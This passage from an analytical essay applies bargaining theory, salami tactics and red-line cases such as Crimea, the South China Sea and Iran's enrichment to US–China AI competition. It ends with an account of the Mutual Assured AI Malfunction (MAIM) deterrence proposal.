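The model also assumes that victory settles the matter forever. Sabotage that set a rival's AI work back by a year would settle very little, and the attacker might soon face the same decision again. But a state risks and loses much less through sabotage than through war, so it might try sabotage even when the formula implies that an invasion isn't worthwhile. The formula fits all-out war best and gives only loose guidance about milder preventive action.

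Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, which Powell shows can hide a cause of war. Leaders who expect a victory to help them stay in office may prefer to fight even when their country as a whole would do better under a settlement, because they would rather have a large share of a smaller total.

### Small shifts that add up

Powell (2004), *The Inefficient Use of Power*, shows how general the commitment problem is by identifying a common mechanism in models of coups, long civil wars and preventive wars between states. In each model, the party that is strong today uses its strength in a way that leaves everyone worse off, because the party that will be strong tomorrow cannot make a believable promise about how it will use that strength.

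The general condition compares the shift in power with the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by force. Let *B* be the value of everything there is to divide, now and later. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and declining sides can each secure at time *t*, and let *M*₁′ be what the rising side will be able to secure one period later. Bargaining fails if

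δ*M*₁′ − *M*₁ > *B* − (*M*₁ + *M*₂).

When Powell applies this to preventive war, the declining state makes the offers and war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the stake. If both states are very patient, they fight when the rising state's chance of winning grows in one period by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). The threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the stake and 25 points if it destroys a fifth. If war destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, so there is no preventive war. These thresholds are higher than Fearon's because the declining state, which makes the offers, now keeps what the two sides save by staying at peace.

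Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power lead to war. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argues that a series of shifts, each too small to cause a war alone, can also cause one if it continues for long enough. Smooth AI progress could therefore be dangerous even though it is unlikely to move military odds by 25 points in any single month. The rising state can wait until it is much stronger before using its new strength, and the declining state knows this.

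In an extension of Powell's example, suppose that war destroys a fifth of the stake, that both states discount the future by 5% a year, and that the rising state's chance of winning grows by 6 points a year, from 20% to 80% in ten years. The declining state can expect 64% of the stake's total value by fighting now (an 80% chance of winning the four-fifths that would survive). The rising state can expect 38%, after discounting, by waiting ten years and then fighting. These shares add up to 102%, so no division can satisfy both states, and the declining state attacks.

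In this example the yearly shift is far below Powell's threshold of 25 points. If the same rise took thirty years, the two claims would never add up to more than about 83%, which leaves room for a deal. So a smooth shift can still be too fast, and someone who judges it only by its largest monthly or yearly step can miss the danger.

Powell also describes a reason for war that requires no shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war would be cheaper than paying forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A long and expensive AI race could create a similar pressure even if neither side was pulling ahead.

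### When a concession makes the rival stronger

The shifts described so far come from outside the bargain, as when one country's economy or research grows faster than another's. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996), what one state gives up makes the other stronger. The usual example is territory, since land taken this year can supply soldiers and bases next year.

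Fearon proves that war does not occur in this model as long as the odds of winning change continuously with the amount of territory held, even though each concession leads to another demand. The state making demands can always find one small enough that the weaker state does no worse by accepting it than by fighting. It then does the same in the next period.

If each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, one state can take a slice of *c*(1 − δ)² from the other each time. With δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, that is 1% of the territory. A state that began with half the land would lose all of it in about fifty slices without going to war.

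In this model, other relations between land and power lead to different outcomes. If small changes in territory near an even division greatly change the odds of winning a war, the state that starts out weaker slowly and peacefully loses almost everything. If they change the odds less, the two states usually settle into a rough balance with a stable border.

War becomes possible when a small concession would sharply raise the other side's odds of winning. Suppose a river separates two states, and an army with a foothold on the far bank could go on to conquer the country. The defender may prefer to fight rather than give up even a narrow strip along the bank, because the other side would make its next demand from a much stronger position. A similar problem arises if the states can trade territory only in large blocks. In either case, one side must also be dissatisfied enough to prefer war to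 the current division.

Fearon finds that a jump in power of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on war having a one-time cost, which becomes trivial when states give almost as much weight to the distant future as to the present. If war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the stake, it takes a jump of at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain. Small jumps are therefore less dangerous than Fearon's model suggests.

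Fearon's 1996 result does not rule out smooth AI progress leading to war. The result requires a smooth relation between what a state concedes and the odds of winning, while METR's curve relates capability to time. A country's laboratories can improve their models without a rival conceding anything, and in that case the earlier conditions on speed and cost apply.

The 1996 result is more relevant where one country's progress depends on what another allows, as with exports of advanced chips. A government can permit a few more chips each year and see how the balance of power changes. That may keep the peace unless, at some point, additional chips give the buyer an ability, such as finding hidden missile submarines, that suddenly improves its chances of winning a war.

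### Paying for peace a little at a time

Concessions can also be regular payments. Schwarz and Sonin (2004) argue in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* that a continuous stream works better than a lump sum. An aggressor that has already received everything gains nothing by keeping its promise, but the prospect of another payment gives it a reason to stay at peace. They mention medieval cities that made yearly payments to stronger neighbors.

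Schwarz and Sonin prove that if both sides are risk-neutral, some stream of payments can keep the peace even though the payments strengthen the aggressor. The proof fails if the sides are risk-averse, meaning that each further loss hurts more than the one before. The victim has to pay more as the aggressor grows stronger, and may prefer fighting early to making those later payments. In one of the paper's numerical examples, no peaceful arrangement exists.

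Risk aversion widens the range of acceptable deals in Fearon's simple model of dividing a fixed stake, where a concession does not weaken the state that makes it. When concessions do weaken that state, risk aversion can narrow the range. A government that fears total domination by a rival with advanced AI is probably very averse to risk, so it may well refuse even small concessions that would strengthen the rival.

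### Bargaining over the shift itself

Most of these models leave out an obvious remedy, an agreement by the rising state to grow less. Fearon mentioned this possibility in 1995, and *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) worked it out formally. In its two-period model, states bargain over military capabilities as well as territory, and they never go to war, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. A rising state that gives up capability now can make a believable promise about its later behavior because it will lack the strength to break it.

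States have often made bargains of this sort. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their fleets, and the United States scrapped battleships it had already begun to build. After the Second World War, France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that neither could secretly prepare for war. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul held his navy to about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Chadefaux thinks many similar cases go unrecorded, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may quietly decide not to build.

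Such bargains can still fail. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, cannot be acquired in small amounts, so the rising state cannot give up just enough to satisfy its rival. Bargaining can also break down if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one and will not make sacrifices now. Domestic politics or third countries may make the drawbacks of a deal too great.

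Another difficulty is that the same resource can provide both wealth and military power. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbors.

This last problem is serious for AI. Unlike a battleship, which has little use outside war, a model that can help plan an attack may also write software and design drugs, so a country that held back its AI to reassure a rival would give up a good deal of income as well as military strength. Another obstacle is that a country cannot hand back what its researchers have learned.

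Chadefaux answers that intangible strengths such as knowledge matter mostly in combination with material ones, so limiting the material ones can be enough. For AI, those would be chips and data centers, which are easier to count than ideas. But the limit would have to tighten as researchers learned to do more with the same hardware.

A leading country might instead keep its capability and try to show that it will not abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The paper concludes that this would be hard if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and want to use it against them. Success might then require technical breakthroughs and a large policy effort.

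According to the paper, adversaries would more realistically be unsure, and even imperfect reassurance might then keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. Friendly statements would achieve little in Fearon's model, because the declining state already understands its rival's motives and expects any state in the rival's position to use its strength. A commitment would help there only if it limited what the leading country could do with its advantage.

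## Salami tactics and faits accomplis

States often take what they want without first making the demands that bargaining models assume. Strategists call such a gain a fait accompli, and the other side has to accept it or escalate to undo it. Salami tactics are a series of faits accomplis, each too small to justify a major response. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have cut off his domestic rivals like slices of sausage, as Maass (2021) recounts in *Salami Tactics*. Some critics of AI deterrence think gradual AI progress would defeat a worried rival's threats in much the same way.

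### How small steps defeat a large threat

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explains salami tactics with the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which hardly counts as going in. If nobody objects, he stands up, and he is no wetter than before. Next he wades at the same depth, then occasionally goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out. Before long his parents are asking only that he stay within view.

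None of these steps was bad enough for the parents to make a scene. Each step they allowed also made the next harder to forbid, because the two were so similar.

Threats of war have the same weakness. No government goes to war because a few drunken soldiers strayed over the border, so every commitment has a threshold below which it does not apply, and usually nobody knows exactly where it is. A challenger can look for this threshold by stopping a convoy or flying over a frontier. If the other side reacts, the challenger calls the incident a mistake; otherwise it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the first as a precedent.

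Maass models the defender's decision. Suppose that a challenger has just taken something worth *i* to the defender, who expects to lose a further *x* later by doing nothing. Retaliation costs *r* and has a probability *v* of saving both. The defender does better to give in when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*).

Suppose the whole stake is worth 100 to the defender, and retaliating would lose it 20 and has a one-half chance of success. A challenger that takes everything at once should expect retaliation, because retaliating would save the defender 50 on average, more than the 20 it would lose. But if the challenger takes only 10, and the defender believes it will stop there, retaliating would save only 5 on average, so the defender gives in. It gives in again each time a later slice looks like the last.

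A defender who foresaw the whole series would treat all 100 as at stake from the start and fight over the first slice, but that foresight has to come in time. Suppose retaliation can protect what is left but cannot win back earlier slices. Once 60 is gone, fighting saves at most half of the remaining 40, which is no more than it costs. From then on, even a defender who expects to lose everything has no reason to fight, although the slice that brought the loss to 60 looked just like the others.

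### How often states take territory this way

Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted 112 cases between 1918 and 2016 in which a state seized territory by fait accompli. Over the same period, publicly declared threats led a state to hand over territory only 13 times. The comparison excludes private threats, which may have worked more often, and gains other than land.

Some of these seizures were large. When Russia took Crimea in 2014, Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, but suffered only one casualty, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*.

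Altman's later book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024. According to a summary by Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026), *Dan Altman: Taking Territory*, states before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, whereas today they more often seize a small area and then try to avoid a war. They don't always succeed, and miscalculated seizures have set off many of the wars since 1945.

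Maass identifies five conditions that make salami tactics attractive and traces them through two cases two centuries apart.

| Condition | United States in Florida, 1810–1819 | Russia in Georgia and Ukraine, 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost the defender a lot | Spain feared that a war would finish off its American empire | The United States feared a war with a nuclear power |
| The defender is unlikely to reverse the gain | Rebels, and later General Jackson's troops, took nearly all the Spanish forts | Russian troops quickly controlled the ground |
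| The gain is cheap | Washington relied on a few agents, local rebels and frontier militias | Local forces were weak, and Crimea fell almost without bloodshed |
| The challenger can calm fears of further gains | Presidents disowned the raids and offered Spain a firm border further west | Putin blamed local "self-defense groups" and cited self-determination |
| Further gains are possible | The rest of Florida, and later Texas | Eastern Ukraine after Crimea |

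Maass chose both cases because they fitted the model's assumptions, so they illustrate how the tactic works but cannot show how often it succeeds. They also show that a challenger doesn't need a master plan, since the fall of Ukraine's president in 2014 seems to have surprised Putin, who then took what he could.

Crimea differs from Florida in that Putin probably expected punishment. Russia's prime minister later said sanctions had cost more than $100 billion. Maass thinks Putin went ahead because he valued Crimea highly and sanctions were unlikely to make him return it. In February 2022, after Maass's article appeared, Russia abandoned salami tactics and invaded Ukraine on a large scale. Western governments then imposed much heavier sanctions and sent Ukraine large quantities of arms, but still did not fight Russia themselves.

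### China's islands

China's island building in the South China Sea is a good example of a gray-zone campaign, one that falls between ordinary diplomacy and war. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea*, it began in September 2013 on reefs in the Spratly Islands. China already occupied these reefs, but several neighbors also claimed them.

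During 2014 a single dredger, the Tianjing, worked on five of the reefs. War on the Rocks reports that the ship can move more than 100,000 cubic meters of sand a day. The Philippines protested and published photographs. In August the United States proposed that all claimants freeze such work, but China refused.

By the following spring, the sand had become military outposts. Rapp-Hooper (2015) told a US congressional commission on May 13 that satellite images showed garrisons, guns and radars, and that Fiery Cross Reef would have a 3,000-meter runway, long enough for any Chinese aircraft. Chinese officials described the islands as mainly civilian. The USCC's *Naming and Shaming* (2015) records that the American, Japanese and Australian defense ministers expressed "serious concern" at a conference in Singapore later that month. The American defense secretary also said the islands would not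 restrict US ships and aircraft.

On June 16, China announced that it would soon finish the reclamation, and over the summer its leaders repeatedly said the work was finished. CNAS's *American Strategy in the South China Sea* (2015) noted in September that new images seemed to show dredgers still working around two reefs, and perhaps three airstrips under construction. In October an American destroyer sailed close to one of the new islands. An international tribunal ruled against China in July 2016, and China rejected the ruling. It kept fortifying the islands but did not dredge again on the scale of 2014 and 2015.

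No other government tried to remove an island at any stage. A single load of sand was not worth a war, and once the islands had runways, only force could have undone the work. Commercial satellites photographed the construction and newspapers printed the pictures, so governments could see what was happening, but they had no obvious moment to act.

### Defenses

One defense is a tripwire, a small force placed where an attacker must run into it. Schelling borrows a comparison with a jeweler's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but only noisily. The Western garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city, but the Soviet Union would have had to attack the garrison to take it. Altman, in slides published by the research company NSI (2018), judges that tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, though putting one in place can provoke the other side. Maass has more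 confidence in forces that can delay or defeat a seizure, because a defender relying on a tripwire must still decide whether to fight a war over something minor.

The Philippines has an unusual tripwire at Second Thomas Shoal, where a few marines live on a warship that Manila ran aground in 1999. CSIS's *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* describes how Chinese patrol ships, a warship and some thirty fishing boats gathered there in May 2013. The Philippine defense secretary said the marines would fight to the last man, and in June a supply mission reached them without interference. But a Chinese rear admiral had meanwhile recommended a "cabbage strategy" on television, surrounding such outposts with layers of fishing boats, patrol ships and warships until the troops ran out of food. A tripwire is much less useful against a siege because the besieger can force the troops out without attacking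 them.

Another defense is to answer small steps with small penalties. Schelling advises against threatening full punishment at some critical amount of misbehavior, because the defender may be unable to define that amount clearly enough for anyone to believe the threat. A man who wants to kick a dog should instead face a modest penalty for each step he takes toward it. The defender can bear to impose these penalties, and the first few teach the man to expect the rest. But this works only if the punishment can also be divided into small pieces.

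A defender can also leave something to chance by creating a risk that events will get out of hand, rather than promising certain war. Suppose the challenger gains 10 from each slice, would lose 500 in a war, and faces a 3% chance of war each time it takes a slice. Its expected loss from war is then 15 per slice, so even the first is not worth taking, and ten slices would carry a 26% chance of war. The defender needs to set up this risk beforehand, for example with standing orders to local commanders, because after losing a slice it would have little reason to gamble over it. Schelling suggests that a reputation for occasionally overreacting can serve the same purpose, much as a few booby traps in random places can make up for the lack of a reliable tripwire. He thinks the Korean War may have begun with a move that its planners expected to be too small to provoke an American response.

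### Does AI progress work the same way?

Wildeford and Delaney say in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has a "salami slicing problem", because nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. If the United States moves toward superintelligence gradually, they ask, what level of AI should China refuse to accept? The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) raises the same problem for AI that improves AI. The speedup that models give researchers grows smoothly, so it is hard to argue at any particular time that a country has crossed the line.

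Much of the comparison between AI progress and salami tactics holds. No single model would justify a missile strike, and whoever wants to stop the process would have to escalate. As Wildeford and Delaney observe, governments see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable.

Most of Maass's conditions also seem to apply. Retaliation could lead to war between nuclear powers and might achieve little, since a developer can rebuild a data center or restart training from a saved copy. Further gains are likely. Fears are fairly easy to calm because AI models have real civilian uses. MIRI notes that models improve broadly, so a company that is only trying to build a better programmer may also get a better AI researcher. Low cost is the condition that fits worst, since leading models are expensive to develop, though paying customers cover part of the bill.

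The comparison is weaker in one respect, because companies rather than states take most of the steps in AI. A state using salami tactics keeps each step below its rival's threshold and can back off if it meets resistance. AI companies mostly release models to make money and beat their competitors, and they do not hold back an advance because it might alarm a foreign government. The steps have been small because the technology has improved that way, so a large and provocative one could come without anyone deciding to risk it. A rival also learns little about a government's intentions from a company's product launches. But companies that care about profit may respond to modest penalties that would not stop a government set on conquest.

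AI progress also takes nothing directly from the rival. Unlike Spain, which lost forts, China loses no territory when an American company trains a better model, and it may even benefit from using the model. In Maass's formula, *i* is close to zero and almost all of the loss is in *x*, which is a forecast, so it is even easier to do nothing at each step. China's islands are a closer parallel than Crimea, because China was building on reefs it already held and its rivals worried mainly about what the islands would let it do later.

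Finally, both sides advance at once. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and if neither side gains on the other, it is hard to say that either is losing slices. A defender of MAIM pointed out in a comment on their article that a small gap in time can still become a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. If capability is measured by METR's time horizon, a country six months ahead has 1.8 times its rival's capability when the horizon doubles every seven months and 3.2 times when it doubles every 3.6 months. So the laggard can fall further behind in capability while staying six months behind, without the leader doing anything new that the laggard could object to.

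These differences affect which defenses work. A tripwire works only if the challenger has to cross a boundary, which a laboratory does not do when it improves its own models at home. Small penalties for small steps, such as gradually tighter export controls, are more practical. Schelling noticed that this kind of pressure has no dramatic starting point either. Cutting off supplies does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so the target never faces a sudden act that it has to respond to.

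A state that wants to slow its rival's AI can therefore use salami tactics too. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, which slowed the work but did not stop it. MIRI warns that it has seen only a limited number of these exercises, but they suggest that smooth progress could lead to constant low-level sabotage even if no moment ever seems right for a major strike.

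## Red lines on a continuous scale

A government that expects salami tactics can announce beforehand which step it will not accept. This limit is called a red line, a phrase that took on this meaning in the 1970s, when Israel set limits on the Syrian army in Lebanon. Armies can easily recognize a limit such as a river or a ban on poison gas. A limit on something that grows smoothly, such as a uranium stockpile or an AI model's ability, needs other support because nothing changes at the chosen number.

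### Fighting over one percentage point

Natural uranium contains too little of the isotope needed for a bomb, so states enrich it to raise that isotope's share. A government might forbid its rival to enrich to 90%, roughly weapons grade, but tolerate anything lower. The rival could then enrich to 89% and wait. If it later went to 90%, the government would have to fight over one percentage point after having tolerated 89%, and both sides know this. A lower line has the same problem, since at 50% they would be fighting over the step from 49%.

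Suppose a war would do the government 20 units of harm and each percentage point of enrichment does 1 unit. Fighting to reverse a one-point step makes sense only if letting it pass would do at least 19 more units of harm. It might if the rival, having gone unpunished, would ignore the government's other threats. But the rival will draw that lesson only if both sides already regard 90% as the line. A red line on a continuous scale therefore works partly because people believe in it, and it can fail once they stop.

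In 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, to keep enrichment at or below 5%. By 1986 American officials had concluded that Pakistan had gone higher. American aid continued anyway, because Washington needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan and was unwilling to lose it over a few percentage points of enrichment.

### Four weaknesses

*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest between one side that sets lines and another that looks for ways to advance without openly attacking. A line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete.

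Reagan's 5% line was arbitrary, because 6% was hardly more dangerous. A line can also be imprecise, so that the two sides can read it differently. In the 1960s, for example, Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When American officials asked in 1968 what that meant, the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, suggested that a weapon did not count as introduced if nobody had tested or announced it.

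If a line is unverifiable, the defender cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it, or cannot convince anyone else that it has. A ban on assembling a bomb is unverifiable in this sense, because the work can be done in a small workshop. An incomplete line leaves open another route to the same end. A ban on extracting plutonium, for example, still allows a bomb made from uranium.

A state can also make the parts of a weapon without assembling them. Levite and Dalton (2026) begin a study of the nuclear threshold with a February 2024 television interview with Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency. Salehi compared nuclear technology to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, each for its own purpose.

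A nuclear test avoids most of these problems. It either happens or it doesn't, and instruments around the world can usually detect it. But Israel has never openly tested a weapon, and Pakistan could build one about a decade before its first tests in 1998. A state that does test already has the bomb, so the clearest signal comes too late for prevention. An AI system that had already given one country a decisive strategic advantage would be a similarly late signal. Governments that want to act earlier usually have to pick a point on a smooth scale.

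### How a number becomes a line

Publicly committing to a number can give a leader a reason to fight over a small step, because backing down would look weak to voters and allies. Fearon calls this an audience cost. But it is an unreliable reason. Gould-Davies points out that what governments say they would never accept, and even what they believe, can change quickly.

Precedent can also make a threshold easy to recognize. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb falls smoothly as enrichment rises, with no break at 20%. But export rules and inspections have used 20% as the boundary between low and high enrichment for decades, so specialists everywhere know it.

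Treaties can make even a very precise limit work. A 2015 agreement allowed Iran to keep 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a state make plutonium. In November 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found 130.1 tonnes. No government would have gone to war over a tenth of a tonne, but Iran soon shipped 11 tonnes abroad. It was getting relief from sanctions under the agreement, and the inspectors' measurement was hard to dispute.

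Troops can serve as a tripwire to hold a line on a map, as American troops did in Korea and Berlin, according to World Politics Review's *Without Consensus, U.S. Red Lines Can’t Force Action*. Troops can't guard a level of uranium enrichment such as 20%, but inspectors' seals and cameras do a somewhat similar job. A state that wants to use sealed uranium must break the seals or expel the inspectors. Other governments can treat that visible act as crossing the red line, even though the enrichment scale itself has no visible break.

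### Israel's line on Iranian uranium

On September 27, 2012, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line across a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations, arguing that red lines prevent war rather than lead to it. His speech, published in the Washington Examiner as *Full Text of Netanyahu’s U.N. Address* (2012), divided Iran's uranium enrichment into low, medium and high stages. He put the line before the end of the second stage, which he said Iran would reach by the next spring or summer. He chose enrichment because Israel could see and bomb the large plants it required, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a workshop the size of a classroom.

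Netanyahu did not give the limit in kilograms. The drawing marked the second stage with 90%, meaning the share of the work completed, but some viewers thought it meant uranium enriched to 90%. The Arms Control Association's *The August IAEA Report on Iran* put the limit at about 240 to 250 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

In February 2013 Iran had 167 kilograms of this gas and was making about 15 more each month, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Reconverting Iran’s U3O8 to UF6* (2013). At that rate the stock would have reached 240 kilograms in July. But Iran was turning much of the gas into an oxide for reactor fuel, and centrifuges cannot enrich oxide. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) records that Iran produced 48.5 kilograms of the gas between May and August, yet its stock rose by only 3.8 kilograms,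 to 185.8.

The stock reached 196 kilograms in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *The November IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*. In January 2014 it was 209.1 kilograms, 87% of the way to 240. According to Ynet, Mark Hibbs, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, told reporters that Iran did not want to provoke an Israeli attack.

Iran had other reasons for restraint. Sanctions were hurting its economy, and in June 2013 it elected a president who wanted a deal. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a line, and that debates of this kind tend to neglect the other side's goals. Still, Iran kept its stock of gas below the limit for more than a year, and the Israeli threat very likely played some part in that.

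The line also did not account for Iran's ability to convert the oxide back. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said in April 2013 that Iran could turn the oxide back into material for a bomb in less than a week, which implied that Iran had already crossed the line. Yadlin soon revised this to one or two weeks, and Hibbs thought two weeks was feasible for about 100 kilograms in a small plant. The Institute for Science and International Security wrote in *Iran's Near 20 Percent Stock* that by July 2014 the oxide alone would have been enough for a weapon, but it expected the conversion to take months.

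The line also did not limit centrifuges. Iran's gas stock barely grew in the summer of 2013, but Iran installed another 1,861 centrifuges at its main plant. More centrifuges would let it get from any given stock to a bomb faster, so Iran was shortening the warning time that the line was supposed to protect while still obeying the line.

An agreement then achieved more than the threat had. In November 2013 Iran agreed to get rid of its 20% enriched uranium gas, and by the following July it had diluted or converted all 209.1 kilograms, as World Nuclear News' *Iran eliminates 20% enriched uranium inventory* reports. The 2015 agreement capped enrichment at 3.67%.

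The United States left that agreement in 2018 and drew its own red line the next year. Iran was not to reduce the time it would need to produce a bomb's worth of material, then about one year. Estimates of this "breakout time" depend on how well the centrifuges work and how Iran would arrange them, so the line was arbitrary and hard to verify. Brewer and Nephew correctly predicted its failure in *The new red line on Iran will fail*. Iran cut its breakout time to a few months without an air strike on its enrichment plants.

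In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%. The American envoy Robert Malley warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran got "too close for comfort", as Brewer and Miller recount in *A Redline for Iran?*. By mid-2022 Iran had about one bomb's worth at 60%. Two years later Noronha (2024), in *Blocking the Breakout*, put the stock at 142.1 kilograms, enough for at least three bombs, and urged Washington to declare and enforce a line. (The paper's publisher, JINSA, is an American group that favors a hard policy toward Iran.)

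Middle East Online's *IAEA says Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock grew before Israeli attack* (2025) puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms, or roughly ten bombs' worth, on June 13, 2025, the day Israel attacked. By the 2012 standard, Iran had crossed the line about three years earlier. So even a line that a government has publicly drawn on a chart may not trigger action when a rival crosses it.

### The American warning to Syria

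President Obama told reporters on August 20, 2012, that a red line would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" start to be moved around or used in Syria's civil war. A ban on chemical weapons should be much easier to defend than a limit on uranium, since Schelling's rule of "no gas" needs no explanation. But "a whole bunch" made Obama's red line depend partly on the amount, and the first attacks were small.

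In April 2013 American intelligence agencies judged, with varying confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. Obama asked for firmer evidence. In June the White House said it had that evidence and that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels military support. On August 21 a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count.

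Obama prepared missile strikes. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval, which he seemed unlikely to get. In September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead. By June 2014 Syria had handed over the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared.

*Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, distinguishes red lines meant to deter an act from those meant to compel one. Obama's warning failed to deter the use of sarin, and critics often treat the episode as an empty threat. But the later threat of strikes probably helped compel Syria to surrender most of its stock, though Syria kept some capability and used sarin again in 2017. President Trump responded within days by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

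The small chemical attacks of early 2013 gave Obama time to debate the evidence, and the United States came close to striking only after a massacre. The ban was clear in principle, but its enforcement had come to depend on how many people died and how certain the proof was, so Syria could violate it in small steps.

### Would a vague line work better?

Less than three weeks after Netanyahu's speech, Herzog (2012) warned in *Beyond the Red Line* that a rival may take a line as permission to advance up to it. The rival also decides when to go further, and the defender must then stop it or lose credibility. Guzansky adds that a fixed line invites the rival to get around it while technically obeying it. With a vaguer threat, the defender can choose when and how hard to respond, while the rival has to guess how far it can safely go. Guzansky thinks this can deter well, provided the threats are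 not bluffs.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a rival can advance along a scale from 0 to 100 and gains 1 from each point. If it crosses the line, an attack wipes out its gains and costs it another 60. When the line is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, a rival that advances to *x* can expect

*x*(1 − *x*/100) − 60(*x*/100).

This is greatest at *x* = 20, so the rival stops there. If the rival thinks there is an even chance the defender is bluffing, the risk of attack halves and the rival goes to 70.

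| | Threat certainly real | Even chance of a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line at 50 | Rival stops just short of 50 | Rival stops just short of 50 |
| Line equally likely to be anywhere | Rival stops at 20 | Rival stops at 70 |

The clear line still works despite the doubt because the rival would have to risk all its gains in one step. With the vague line, it can advance a little at a time, and each step that brings no attack is more evidence of a bluff. By the time it reaches 70, it should think a bluff about 77% likely. Vagueness therefore hurts a defender whose threat is doubted, although it helps one whose threat everyone believes. Doubt is common on a continuous scale for the same reason that a line at 90% is hard to defend against a rival already at 89%. Even the clear line fails in this example if the rival thinks a bluff is more than about 69% likely.

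The historical evidence on vague threats is thin. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" for using chemical weapons or destroying Kuwait's oil fields, but did not say what it would be. Iraq did not use chemical weapons in the war, but it set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Since the same vague threat covered both acts, its vagueness is unlikely to have been the main reason Iraq did not use chemical weapons.

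Iran's record seems to support clear red lines, because its stock stayed under a fairly clear limit in 2013 and grew a great deal after Malley's vague warning. But by 2021 Iran had also lost the sanctions relief it was promised, so it had less to gain from holding back.

Altman finds that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a gray area, such as a disputed border or an island between two countries. This suggests a challenge is more likely when it is unclear where a line runs, though the figure would be more informative alongside a count of the gray areas that nobody seized.

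Much of Guzansky's case concerns uncertainty about the timing and force of a response, which a government can preserve while stating exactly where its line is. The rival may still find a way around the line, as Iran did with its oxide and its extra centrifuges, but it can't erode the line by testing where it is.

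## Lines proposed for AI development

The best-known proposal for red lines in AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's project if it sees the rival heading for a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They argue that if all governments know this, none will dare to try for such an advantage.

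### How MAIM would work

The plan mainly concerns the United States and China, which would each threaten the other. Either would have two reasons to attack. Its rival might build a very powerful AI and use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

The possible responses escalate from covert sabotage of the rival's AI work to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on the project, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the milder options gives its rival a chance to stop. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of the plan, adds that the attacker may not know how much force it needs until it has tried those options.

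The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side would answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state would disrupt a rival's project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but it is closer to prevention because the attack could come long before the rival was ready to harm anyone. A government knows to retaliate when missiles are on their way, but under MAIM it has to decide for itself that a project has gone too far.

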